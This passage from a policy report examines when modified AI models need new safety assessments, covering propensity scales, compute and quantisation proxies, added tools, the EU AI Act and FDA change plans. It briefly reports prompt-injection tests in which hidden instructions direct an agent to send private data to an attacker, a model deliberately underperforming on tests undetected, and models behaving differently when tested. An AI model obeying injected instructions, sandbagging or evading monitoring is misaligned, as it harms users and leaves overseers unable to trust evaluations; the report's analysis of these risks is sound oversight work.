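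Three of the study's four authors have since contributed to that work. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, propose a way to put propensities on a numerical scale. The difficulty is that more ability never makes success less likely, while too much or too little of a propensity can cause failure. Someone who is too cautious or too reckless will make bad bets. Their method therefore gives each question an acceptable range, and models the chance of success as:

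P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

Here θ is the model's propensity, and l and u are the lower and upper ends of the acceptable range. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, the parameter a sets its steepness, and A scales the result so that success is certain in the middle of the range. For example, a model might have to choose the fuller of two pots of money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice, but if the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference does.

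Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested twelve models on four propensities: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, introversion, and answering beyond one's knowledge. They used instructions to push each model towards one extreme or the other, and the measured propensity usually followed the instructions closely. They also trained a program to predict which questions a model would get right. Adding propensities to its capability data improved its predictions on unfamiliar benchmarks by 0.019 AUROC, a small but statistically significant gain. However, they changed the models' behaviour through instructions rather than further training, and none of the four propensities resembles a willingness to help with a cyberattack. A reassessment trigger would need scales for more dangerous tendencies, tested on modified models.

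*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) introduces EMERGE, a benchmark that comes closer to what a trigger needs. It covers cases where fine-tuning on a narrow task causes much broader misbehaviour. EMERGE gives a fine-tuned model and its starting version the same prompts and compares how often each shows eight kinds of behaviour. The scoring accounts for how often the starting version already showed each behaviour. EMERGE also tracks refusals and competence, because a model that now refuses everything or has become incoherent may score differently without having developed worse tendencies.

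Even a clear measurement may not settle whether to reassess a model. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) includes a sample report on a fine-tuned model that recommended urgent medical care in 10.8% of cases, down from 29.0%. The report presents this drop as evidence on whether the update was a "substantial modification" under EU law, but notes that the law sets no numerical threshold.

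### How much change is enough

Pacchiardi and colleagues do not propose a threshold for either method. They regard choosing one as mainly a policy decision, and say regulators would need data on how many modified models each threshold would catch. Without a number, a rule has to rely on wording such as Anthropic's "significantly more capable", which leaves much to the developer's judgement.

The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale of general AI capability, shows how hard it is to choose a threshold. In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, the research group Epoch AI put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, five points above the previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to Epoch AI, the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so five points is roughly four months of progress at that rate.

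Whether that counts as a jump depends on what it is compared with. Epoch's trend predicted a record of about 168 in mid-November, with a 90% chance that the next leading model would score between 164.5 and 174. Fable 5.2 scored at the top of that range, somewhat higher than expected. But whether a gain was expected matters little for a safety trigger. A model that scores 14 points higher than the version its developer assessed needs a new assessment even if its score is exactly on trend.

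The previous record is also the wrong reference version, because it belonged to another company's model. If Fable 5.2 is a modified version of Fable 5.1, it should be compared with Fable 5.1. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives Fable 5.1 a score of 164, which suggests a gain of 10 points, or more than eight months of progress at the trend rate. But Lee also gives GPT-6 Astra 166, three points below its November score, so Epoch may have revised its estimates in between. If Fable 5.1's score rose by the same amount, the gain was only about seven points. Evaluators should compare the two versions using scores from the same edition of an index.

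The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's 90% intervals for recent leading models extend about three points either way. If the errors in two scores are independent, the difference between them is uncertain by a little over four points, so a gain of five is barely distinguishable from no change. With a much lower threshold, noise would often trigger reassessments. With a threshold of five, a developer whose models improved at the usual rate would need a full reassessment about every four months. This is much like a fixed schedule, except that reassessments would come sooner if progress accelerated.

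A single index can also hide large differences between abilities. GPT-6 Astra is stronger overall than Fable 5.1 and scored 170 in mathematics, but it scored 164 in software engineering, below Fable 5.1's 167. The difference can be much greater in small models. *Slimming Down LLMs Without Losing Their Minds* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a model with about a billion parameters left its score on a common-sense test almost unchanged, at about 45%, but cut its score on school mathematics problems from 33.5% to 3.7%. An index could hide a gain in one dangerous skill in the same way.

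High scores may not carry over to practical work either. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that neither of the top two models on Epoch's index did real tasks to the standard Epoch expects of its employees. A general index can help detect broad progress, but a safety trigger also needs separate thresholds for skills such as hacking.

### Predicting the change without testing every model

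To avoid testing every modified model, Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider proxies, such as the compute or data used, but say that regulators need evidence that a proxy predicts changes in behaviour. They propose an experiment to provide it:

1. Choose a technique, such as compression or a common type of fine-tuning, and list the settings that describe how strongly someone has applied it.
2. Apply the technique to several models, varying the settings systematically.
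3. Measure how far each model's capability profile moves.
4. If the settings predict the distance well enough, convert the threshold for the profile into a threshold for the settings.

For compression, researchers might store several models' parameters at 8, 6 and 4 bits each and measure the profiles each time. If the results were consistent, a regulator could require reassessment below a certain number of bits, without anyone having to test each compressed model. Similar experiments could show whether a third of the original compute is a sensible threshold. But Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that different fine-tuning methods get different results from the same compute, and that adding a skill is much harder than removing one.

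As of early December 2026, no one appears to have run the whole experiment. Several studies have tested parts of it, with discouraging results for simple proxies. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026) compressed models from 16 bits to 8 and 4 using three methods, and compared their scores on two benchmarks before and after. One method, GPTQ, did less damage than the others, so the number of bits alone is not enough to predict the loss.

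The size of a fine-tuning update can also be a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour changes. Many developers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original parameters and trains a small add-on. The add-on's size depends on a setting called the rank. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), rank 1 caused more broad misbehaviour than rank 64 in a model with 32 billion parameters. A rule that applied only to larger add-ons would have missed the worse case. The effect seemed specific to that model, since it did not carry over to smaller ones. *Not How Many, But Which* (2026) found that training randomly chosen parts of a model left its outputs close to the original's, whereas training carefully selected parts led it to new solutions.

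A proxy that works for one model may fail for another. *Internalizing Tool Knowledge in Small Language Models via QLoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) taught two small models to use tools and then tested their general knowledge. One kept about 80% of its original performance and the other 61%. A regulator would have to repeat the experiment for different models as well as techniques, and update it as both changed.

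Examining the training data itself may be more promising. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) describes a method for predicting unintended behaviour before fine-tuning begins. In one test it predicted that a behaviour would appear 23% of the time, and the actual rate after fine-tuning was 63%. Searches based on keywords or meaning predicted no risk. A developer could use the method to identify models that need more careful testing, but because it underestimated the change by so much, a low prediction would not justify skipping the tests.

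### Testing to decide whether to test

These triggers require developers to test a modified model to find out whether it needs a full reassessment, though this first test can be far smaller than the reassessment itself. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that measuring behavioural change may be "moderately burdensome" unless good proxies become available.

Zhou and colleagues found that a small sample of their 16,108 questions gives results consistent with the full set. Burden and colleagues refer to hundreds of questions per area when discussing this smaller set. A small test measures change more precisely if developers give the original and modified models the same questions. Suppose a model gets half of 400 questions right before a modification, and afterwards a tenth of its answers change from right to wrong or the reverse. The change in its score would have a 95% margin of error of about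 three percentage points, compared with about seven if each model answered a different set of 400 questions.

A quick test will make mistakes, but it can still save a lot of work. If 20 of 1,000 modified models have changed enough to need a full reassessment, a test that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will send 67 models for reassessment instead of 1,000, and miss two. The developers could lower the threshold to miss fewer, but they would then reassess more models unnecessarily.

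Small tests are likely to miss rare behaviour. If a modified model does something dangerous in response to one prompt in 1,000, a test with 400 typical prompts has about a 33% chance of revealing it. Developers can improve the odds by choosing prompts likely to provoke the behaviour, though this won't help if the model behaves differently when tested.

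## Triggers based on new modalities, tools or architecture

A regulator can list the kinds of change that always require a full reassessment, such as new types of input or output (modalities), new tools and new architectures, instead of measuring each change.

The main argument for listing these changes as triggers is that they allow harms the original assessment did not cover. A model that only writes text can explain how to empty someone's bank account, but with a browser and the password it can empty the account itself. Tests without the browser will not show whether it would. Developers also plan these changes in advance, so they can finish the assessment before release. They can tell that the trigger applies without the cost and error of before-and-after tests.

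### Which alterations can change behaviour

Pacchiardi and colleagues divide alterations into three groups, which give a regulator a starting point for a list.

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Changes that cannot alter behaviour | A different file format; different chips or calculation methods that give identical results |
| Changes around the model | Better prompts; tools; scaffolding (software that organises the model's work, sometimes across several copies); new ways of generating answers or choosing among them |
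| Changes to the model itself | Fine-tuning, including distillation; unlearning (removing information); pruning (deleting parameters); quantisation |

A list of triggers can leave out everything in the first group except changes in speed. Pacchiardi and colleagues exempt more efficient code only if the model keeps "a similar pace of interaction" with people and its surroundings. A model that gives the same answers a hundred times faster could send a hundred times as many scam messages in an hour.

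According to the study, money, compute and data are all applicable measures for fine-tuning, distillation and unlearning, but not for quantisation. Quantisation can only be measured by the strength of the compression, such as the number of bits that store each parameter. (One sentence in the study says that compute applies to every alteration, but the more detailed table excludes quantisation.) A compute threshold therefore can't capture quantisation, but a list of triggering changes can include it.

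But a list covers only what its drafters thought of. Pacchiardi and colleagues say their list is not exhaustive, and it omits merging, in which developers combine the parameters of several models into one.

### New inputs and outputs

A new type of input gives attackers another way to make a harmful request. Someone could photograph a chemical's label and type "how do I make this?", and neither the picture nor the words would look dangerous alone. Tests that use only text can't show whether the model would refuse that request. New types of output can also enable harm. For example, a model that can speak could impersonate a relative on the phone.

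OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), a report on the safety testing of an AI agent, describes new tests using disallowed requests that combine text and images. The agent responded safely to 97.9% of the hateful requests, compared with 93.1% for OpenAI's earlier model o3, and to 99.5% of the requests about planning attacks, compared with 100% for o3. The tests did not reveal a serious new danger, but OpenAI could not have known that from text-only tests.

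### Tools and the gains they bring

Tools let a model look up facts, run code and act on other computers. Access to a user's accounts also lets it read private data and act in that person's name. This access makes the model a target for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email, hoping the model will follow them.

Tools can also make a model much more capable for very little training compute. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit for such gains:

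Compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Here C is the compute used to train the original model, and C′ is the compute needed to train a model that performs as well as the improved one without using the improvement. A gain of 5 means the improvement raised a test score as much as training with five times the compute would have.

Davidson and colleagues give the example of Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on factual, mathematical and time-related questions. They estimate that GPT-3 took 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those questions was equivalent to more than a 20-fold increase in training compute. The fine-tuning took about 0.1% of the original training compute, roughly 1/300 of the amount that would make a modifier a provider under the one-third rule.

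The table gives some of their other estimates.

| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of running, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web browser (WebGPT) | More than 13 on a question-answering test | 0.01% | Same |
| Scaffolding that turns the model into an agent (LATS) | More than 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 times |
| Generating 100 answers and picking the best | More than 26 on a maths test | 0.05% | 200 times |
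| Training a small model on a larger one's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | Same |

These figures are rough because Davidson and colleagues relied on published results rather than running experiments, and they have little confidence in any single estimate. The gains also apply only to particular tests. A calculator may help with arithmetic as much as a 20-fold increase in training compute would without helping with translation, whereas extra training tends to help with most tasks. The models are also several generations old, so the figures don't show how much a browser would add to a model released in 2026.

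More recent comparisons mostly mix the effect of the tools with that of a better model. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI launches a general purpose agent in ChatGPT* reports that ChatGPT agent, using tools, scored 27.4% on very hard mathematics problems. The previous best was 6.3%, by a different model, o4-mini. When OpenAI launched its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, it reported that new software for operating a computer, together with the more efficient model, made computer tasks 1.9 times faster, which is a gain in speed rather than ability. The ChatGPT agent card has a cleaner comparison, because OpenAI retested o3 with a browser on questions about facts and people, and it did better than it had without one in its original assessment.

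### Longer and more numerous runs

A developer can also make a model more capable by letting it work for longer or try more often. In its tests of hacking skill, OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent 12 attempts at each challenge. If a model has a 5% chance of succeeding on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has a 46% chance of succeeding at least once in 12 attempts and a more than 99% chance in 100. Extra attempts matter most for tasks such as hacking, where it is easy to tell which attempt worked.

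An accident during the testing of ChatGPT agent showed that less computation can lower a model's scores. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, was testing the agent's knowledge of pathogens and molecular biology when the agent apparently changed. It stopped running long series of searches and calculations and began answering after a single step of about 15 seconds. Its scores on those questions fell below o3's. An assessor who had seen only the short runs would have underestimated the agent.

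A list of triggers could therefore include increases in the time, attempts or parallel copies that users can buy. These increases can be of any size, whereas a browser is either added or not, so the rule needs a threshold, such as ten times the computation used in testing.

### Wider user access

Releasing an unchanged model to more people can increase the risk, because more people may want to misuse it. If one user in 100,000 wants to do so, a model with 200,000 users will have about two such users, and one with 20 million will have about 200. OpenAI listed "broader user reach" among the new risks of ChatGPT agent. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* also treats the number of users and how a developer releases a model as possible sources of systemic risk.

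Developers already decide separately how widely to release dangerous abilities. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI first offered Astra to a limited set of organisations and planned to open it to paying customers within days, but restricted its most powerful hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers. Giving everyone those abilities would remove one of the main precautions at launch without changing the model's parameters.

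### Architecture and compression

Changes to a model's structure are harder to judge by kind, because the same technique can raise one risk and lower another.

- **Merging** could combine one model's knowledge of chemistry with another's willingness to answer anything. Averaging two models' parameters takes almost no compute.
- **Pruning** usually makes a model less capable, according to Pacchiardi and colleagues. But if the deleted parameters help the model refuse dangerous requests, it may become less safe as well.
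- **Distillation** can spread abilities to models that are cheap to copy and run, as with the small model in Davidson and colleagues' estimates that learned from a larger one.
- **Quantisation**, besides its effects on ability and refusals, lets more people run a model on their own hardware, outside the original developer's control.

A new architecture can also make a model harder to supervise. GPT-6 Astra uses a reasoning technique called opaque recurrence, which can make its written reasoning harder for researchers to follow, according to Android Authority. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) confirms that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When researchers told Astra to underperform on tests deliberately, it could do so undetected. The architecture may not be the only cause, since OpenAI's chief scientist partly attributed the difficulty to more capable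 models needing fewer words to solve a problem. Astra is a new model, so OpenAI would have assessed it anyway. But if a developer made a similar change to an existing model, it might lose a way to detect misbehaviour even if the model's scores on ability tests barely changed.

### OpenAI's move to an agent with tools

ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, is a well-documented example of a developer adding tools. OpenAI combined two existing products, one that researched questions on the web and another that operated a browser. OpenAI also added a terminal for running code and connections to services such as Google Drive. It described the agent as a new model in the o3 family, so both the model and its tools changed.

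OpenAI tested the agent's dangerous abilities again. Its hacking skill was similar to o3's, and even with a browser it scored no higher than earlier models on virology troubleshooting. SecureBio found it roughly equal to o3 on tasks that needed little research, but better when it could search the scientific literature. It answered 4 of 10 very hard biology questions, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. SecureBio had deliberately chosen questions that depended on such searches and that o3 usually got wrong, so the result shows where tools help but doesn't measure their average benefit.

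OpenAI treated the agent as having "High" biological and chemical capability, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first OpenAI product to be classified this way. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent met the definition, but its earlier models had been close, and it reasoned that several small gains could together take a model past the threshold. Tools were only part of the reason for the decision. OpenAI later gave its gpt-5-thinking model the same classification, also citing the agent.

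The tools affected the rest of the assessment more directly. OpenAI warned that prompt injection could do more damage than before because the agent had more tools at once, and it tested for this separately. When hidden instructions told the agent to fetch private data and send it to an attacker, the agent resisted 67% of the time, compared with 75% for the o3 version of the earlier browsing product. These were difficult tests of the model alone, without the other safeguards. Still, a general test of ability would not have revealed the decline.

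For the launch, OpenAI turned off the agent's memory of past conversations, limited what the terminal could download, and made the agent pause on sensitive websites if the user stopped watching. It said it might revisit these restrictions. Lifting one would give the agent new access without any training, so a list of changes that trigger a new assessment would need to include removing safeguards as well as adding tools.

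### Dots and access that users add

Users make some of the important changes to Dots, the newer agents that OpenAI launched in September 2026 on its existing GPT-6 Astra model. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) reports that each Dot has its own cloud computer. Dots can browse, send emails and make purchases, but what each one can do depends on the accounts its user connects, according to Forlini's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). Parvez's *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (2026) notes that such agents can access emails, logins and calendars.

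A Dot that can only read a calendar poses little danger. If its user later connects an email account and a payment card, an attacker could email it instructions to spend money. The developer has changed nothing and may not know which accounts a user will combine. Reassessing the model after every new connection would be impractical, so the developer has to assess the permissions it offers before anyone uses them.

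In an appendix added to Astra's system card, OpenAI described Dots as "built on existing model and agent capabilities". That is a reasonable argument for reusing earlier tests of the model. But an agent that is always on and connected to someone's accounts can do harm that the same model could not do in an ordinary chat, so existing capabilities alone don't justify skipping an assessment of the new access.

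On 2 December, OpenAI extended Dots from its $100-a-month plan to its $20 plan, and to the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. In November, it had begun sending some Dots tasks to cheaper models instead of Astra. An assessment of Astra's resistance to prompt injection does not show how well the cheaper models resist it, even though the user sees the same product with the same permissions. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* records similar changes in the models available to that product. A list of triggers must therefore also cover replacing a model inside an existing system.

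### Whether a tool changes the model or only the system

Pacchiardi and colleagues treat tools and scaffolding as separate from the model because adding them doesn't change its parameters. This is sensible for deciding whether a model is new, since otherwise one model used in fifty products with different tools would count as fifty models. It also fits the definition that Sun and colleagues propose.

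The Code of Practice uses the word "model" more broadly. In its glossary, one model may have many versions, including "versions with access to different tools". Evaluators must give a model tools and scaffolding that match its expected use. These include integrations the developer is planning or considering, and those it knows people use with similar models, unless it can rule out similar use of its own model. A developer whose competitors' models control browsers would therefore usually have to test its own model with a browser, even if it sold the model without one. Under the Code, additional tools and more inference compute can also make an earlier assessment out of date.

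The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Pacchiardi and colleagues ask when a model becomes a different model, leaving open how far regulators should consider the system around it, while the Code's drafters ask how much harm the model could do. Giving a model a browser can therefore require a new assessment even if it is still the same model.

For that second question, the Code has the better approach, because it is hard to describe a model's danger without assuming some tools. Without any tools, OpenAI's Astra could describe a cyberattack but not carry it out. OpenAI rated the model's hacking ability "Critical" because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems "with the right tools and access".

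The narrow definition can also treat equally capable products differently. Pacchiardi and colleagues count adding a browser as a change to the model if the developer first fine-tunes the model to use it, but not if the model can already use one. Newer models need less special training to use tools, so a rule that covered only changes to the model would miss more and more cases.

A practical dispute remains over who should do the assessment. A company that connects a powerful model to laboratory equipment knows far more about that equipment than the model's developer does. The Code requires the developer to consider uses it can reasonably foresee, but the developer may not foresee an unusual combination of model and equipment. The company has used no training compute, so it does not become the model's provider under the one-third rule.

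Companies can also dispute the boundary when something goes wrong. Sun and colleagues describe how Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company, responded to privacy complaints by arguing that its algorithm was separate from its database of faces. The company kept operating in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia, mainly because of differences in privacy law. The case still shows why regulators should say explicitly whether a duty covers the model, the tools or both.

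### The cost of a literal rule

Most product updates add something, so a rule requiring a full reassessment after any new tool or input would apply almost constantly. OpenAI launched more than 20 products at a single event in September 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse*). The Code suggests that evaluators need at least 20 working days for most systemic risks and testing methods. If each product had needed its own assessment, one team assessing them in turn would have needed at least 400 working days, or more than a year and a half. Some could have shared an assessment, and many probably posed no new serious risk.

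A rule can reduce the burden by counting only changes that matter. The Code requires developers to update the assessment when they have reasonable grounds to believe that a change has "materially undermined" their reasons for accepting the risk. Giving a model access to a bank account would probably qualify, but a cosmetic change to its chat window would not. However, someone has to judge which changes are material, so the rule loses much of the simplicity that made a list attractive.

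A regulator could instead require a full reassessment only for the first tool of each type. A developer would assess its first browser thoroughly and give later ones a quick check. This rule would have worked badly for ChatGPT agent, because earlier OpenAI products could already browse and do research, and part of the new danger came from combining those abilities. The rule would have to cover new combinations too, and these are far more numerous than new tools, since ten tools can form 45 pairs.

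For products like Dots, it makes more sense to assess the widest access the developer intends to allow. OpenAI could test a Dot with email, payments, files and a browser all connected, and treat any smaller set of permissions as covered. It would need to test some smaller sets too, in case removing a tool also removed a safeguard, such as an email account that sends the user warnings. A service outside the tested set, a much longer running time or a different underlying model would then require another review. Davidson and colleagues also suggest preparing for improvements that nobody has invented yet by leaving a "safety buffer", which means introducing protections before a model reaches the level of ability that developers consider dangerous.

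## Triggers based on effect on the approved safety findings

A rule triggered only by "material" changes has to define "material". Product-safety law defines it by the findings that supported a product's approval. If a change makes those findings unreliable, the product needs a new assessment, however small the change is. For example, a manufacturer could rewrite thousands of lines of the code that prints an infusion pump's reports without affecting any patient, but one wrong digit elsewhere in the software could make the pump deliver ten times the intended dose.

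CERRE describes the Blue Guide's version of this test, which has three conditions: the product's performance, purpose or type has changed in a way that the initial risk assessment did not foresee; the change has created a different hazard or raised the level of risk; and someone is supplying the product or putting it into use. The AI Act applies a similar test to high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment.

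### The EU definition of "substantial modification"

Article 3(23) of the Act defines a substantial modification as a change to an AI system after its release that meets two conditions:

substantial modification = unforeseen change + (effect on compliance or new intended purpose)

A change is unforeseen if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment. This assessment is the procedure for showing that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as training data, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The intended purpose is the use for which the provider assessed the system.

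CERRE gives the example of a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer then uses it to choose existing staff for promotion, gives it their performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. These changes are likely to count as a substantial modification if the initial assessment did not anticipate them. The case is less clear if the retailer only uses the vendor's settings to change the scoring weights and lower the shortlist cut-off. The code and training data stay the same, but the system may now favour different applicants.

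The phrase about compliance could cover only changes that break a requirement, or any change in how well the system meets one. CERRE takes the wider view, under which retraining could count if it changed the system's accuracy for different groups of people. *Recital 128*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, is wider still. It covers changes that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. Recitals guide interpretation but are not binding by themselves. Still, "may affect" is the more practical wording for a trigger, because a provider often can't tell whether a change has affected compliance until it has done much of the testing.

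Under the EU AI Act, a system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if the same customer keeps using it. According to *Article 43*, in the European Commission's online edition, providers carry out this assessment themselves, without an outside body, for most of the sensitive uses the Act lists, including recruitment. The company that would pay for a reassessment therefore usually decides whether one is due, and then does it.

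### Changes set out in advance

Article 43(4) exempts changes to a system that keeps learning after release if the provider determined those changes, and their effect on performance, at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. For example, an exam-marking system might adjust itself in response to teachers' corrections. If the provider assessed and documented a range of adjustment beforehand, the system can change within that range without a new assessment.

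The exemption mentions only systems that learn continuously, but the definition in Article 3(23) has a similar effect for systems that a provider retrains from time to time. If the provider planned the retraining in its initial assessment, the change counts as foreseen. CERRE points out that this gives providers a strategic choice, since a broad initial assessment costs more at the start but covers more of the later changes.

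A planned change to one system can still undermine the safety findings about another. CERRE describes a hospital with several AI systems from different vendors. One estimates each patient's surgical risk, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The first vendor recalibrates its system on newer patient data, as its change plan allows, and the estimates become more accurate for elderly patients. But the second vendor tested the alarm system with the old estimates, so the unchanged alarm system may now miss patients who are deteriorating.

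Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, argue that users learn from experience when to trust a system, and that permitted updates can make this knowledge out of date. They propose thresholds above which a provider must tell users about a change, even if it requires no new assessment. Telling users about every update would overload them.

### When the EU duties start

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. It did not postpone the duty to reassess high-risk systems in Article 43, which is in a different part of the Act. But that duty has little practical effect until the rules that classify these systems and set their requirements apply.

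Systems already in use on those dates are exempt from the rules unless they later undergo "significant changes in their designs", though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Recital 177 of the Act treats a significant design change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. For an older system, the trigger therefore determines whether it needs a first assessment under the Act, and whether it needs a later one.

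### How the FDA treats a changed device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has much more experience with this kind of trigger. Many medium-risk medical devices reach the US market through a "510(k)" submission, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The manufacturer must submit a new 510(k) if it later makes a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or a major change to its intended use.

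The FDA's 2017 guidance, *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change to an Existing Device*, turns this into a series of questions:

1. Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect on the device? If so, the manufacturer records its reasoning and needs no new submission.
2. Does the change only return the device to the specifications of the most recently cleared version, for example by fixing a bug? If so, a record is again enough.
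3. Does the change create or alter a risk of significant harm that the cleared version does not effectively control? Does it involve a new or modified safeguard against such harm? If the answer to either is yes, the manufacturer needs a new submission.
4. Could the change significantly affect clinical functions or performance directly connected with the intended use? If so, the manufacturer needs a new submission.

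If the manufacturer reaches the end without finding a reason to submit, it considers a few further factors, such as changes to the software's architecture, and normally just documents the change.

The manufacturer answers these questions itself, although the FDA can later disagree. The manufacturer compares the modified device with the most recently cleared version, so a series of small changes can together require a new submission. It first decides whether a submission is needed from the effects it expects, then tests the device and reconsiders if the results are unexpected.

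Changes that improve a model can also trigger a new submission. For example, a retrained model that finds many more tumours would probably need one under the fourth question, because its clinical performance has changed significantly. If applied strictly, the guidance would discourage manufacturers from retraining their models often, even when retraining would help patients.

### Pre-approved change plans

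The FDA's solution is to approve some changes before the manufacturer makes them. It does this through a "predetermined change control plan", which Congress gave it explicit authority to authorise in December 2022. According to the FDA's guidance for AI devices, a plan should have three parts. The manufacturer describes the specific modifications it intends to make, explains how it will collect data and retrain, test and release each new version, and assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they might interact. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and modifications that follow the plan then need no further submission.

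Suppose a manufacturer sells software that looks for collapsed lungs in adults' chest X-rays. The FDA has authorised a plan that lets the manufacturer retrain the model every three months on new X-rays of adults from the same types of machine. The manufacturer must test each new version on 2,000 X-rays that it never uses for training, 400 of which show a collapsed lung. The new version must find at least 92% of the collapsed lungs and correctly clear at least 90% of the other patients. The table shows three possible updates.

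| Version | Collapsed lungs found | Other patients correctly cleared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared version | 368 of 400 (92%) | 1,440 of 1,600 (90%) | On the market |
| Retrained on new adult X-rays | 376 (94%) | 1,456 (91%) | Inside the plan; the manufacturer documents and releases it |
| Retrained on new adult X-rays, with a worse outcome | 360 (90%) | 1,472 (92%) | Fails the plan's test; the manufacturer records the failure and does not release it |
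| Retrained on adults' and children's X-rays, for use with both | 380 (95%) | 1,472 (92%) | Outside the plan; needs a new submission |

The last version has the best results, but they cover only adults. The FDA has no findings on how well the software works for children, whose X-rays look different, and a missed collapsed lung could kill a child. The third and fourth questions in the guidance both point to a new submission. Under the EU definition, the change would probably be a substantial modification, because the provider did not plan it and it alters the intended purpose.

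The amount of retraining does not affect whether a change stays inside the plan. The manufacturer could stay inside it after retraining on a million new X-rays of adults, but fall outside it after retraining on a few hundred X-rays of children. The plan works because the software does one job and the manufacturer can measure its performance with a fixed test.

### Why the test is hard to apply to general-purpose models

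A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose. If a developer offers a model for writing, coding, research and conversation, almost any new use is one that it already allowed. Pacchiardi and colleagues conclude that the EU definition does not carry over directly to these models. They also find the part about compliance uninformative, because it doesn't say how much a model has to change before the provider has new obligations. (The Commission's separate "significant change" test for modifiers of these models leaves the same gap, which it fills with the one-third rule.)

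The underlying idea can still work if the developer writes down the findings it relied on when it decided to release the model. Suppose the company that changed its model four times had relied on three findings: that the model lacked the expertise to help someone make a pathogen, that it refused dangerous requests, and that it could only produce text. The extra scientific training casts doubt on the first finding. The fine-tuning on customer-service conversations and the compression cast doubt on the second. The browser contradicts the third. This trigger could cover all four changes, including the two that took almost no training compute. The Code of Practice's "materially undermined" test works similarly.

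But only the browser clearly contradicts a finding before any testing. For the other three changes, the developer has to suspect that something is wrong or run tests to find out. It must also have already written down the relevant finding. A developer that never considered whether its model could manipulate people has no finding about manipulation for a later change to undermine.

Pre-approved change plans are even harder to transfer. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider a version in which the developer works out, before release, how far a given amount of fine-tuning could change a model's behaviour, and adds enough safeguards to cover the worst case. They doubt that such predictions will be possible soon, arguing that nobody can in general anticipate how a deep learning model will change before seeing the data it will learn from.

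*The regulation of fine-tuning* (Hacker and Holweg, December 2025) proposes a compromise for general-purpose models. It combines a compute threshold with a structured check for whether the modification has introduced a new risk or amplified an old one. Hacker and Holweg also want developers to keep a copy of the original model, so that testers can find out whether a harmful answer comes from the original or from the modification. Anyone who substantially modified a model would become its provider under the AI Act and its manufacturer under EU product liability law, and could have to pay for harm caused by a defect. That would give modifiers a financial reason to check for risks, but the structured check would still depend on someone foreseeing what might go wrong.

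### Assessing a training recipe

If nobody can calculate how training will change a model, a developer could measure the change by training the model many times. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (Choi, Kang and Ahn, 2026) proposes assessing a "recipe" instead of one finished model. A recipe consists of the starting model, the training data, the procedure and settings, the software, and the rules for what varies at random. Two runs of the same recipe can produce quite different models because chance affects, for example, the order of the training examples.

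Choi and colleagues looked at the published documentation of 300 fine-tuned language models. They found results from more than one training run for only three of the models, and found no information on how often training failed for any of the 300. A customer who reruns one of these training recipes therefore can't tell how likely the new model is to be bad.

In their main experiment, they trained models to detect whether an answer to a question was made up. They used nine starting models, with up to 14 billion parameters, and four amounts of training data, which gave 36 recipes. They ran each recipe 59 times, for 2,124 runs in total. A run failed if the resulting model scored below 0.70 on balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on made-up answers and on genuine ones. (Guessing would score 0.50.)

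Average scores hid many of the failures. Of the 27 recipes that averaged at least 0.70, 15 failed in more than one run in ten. One recipe averaged 0.88, but 12 of its 59 runs scored below 0.70, several of them close to chance. Most of the other runs scored about 0.97, so almost none scored near the average.

Choi and colleagues instead count the failures and calculate an upper limit on the true failure rate. If a recipe has no failures, the number of runs it needs is:

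N ≥ log δ / log(1 − ε)

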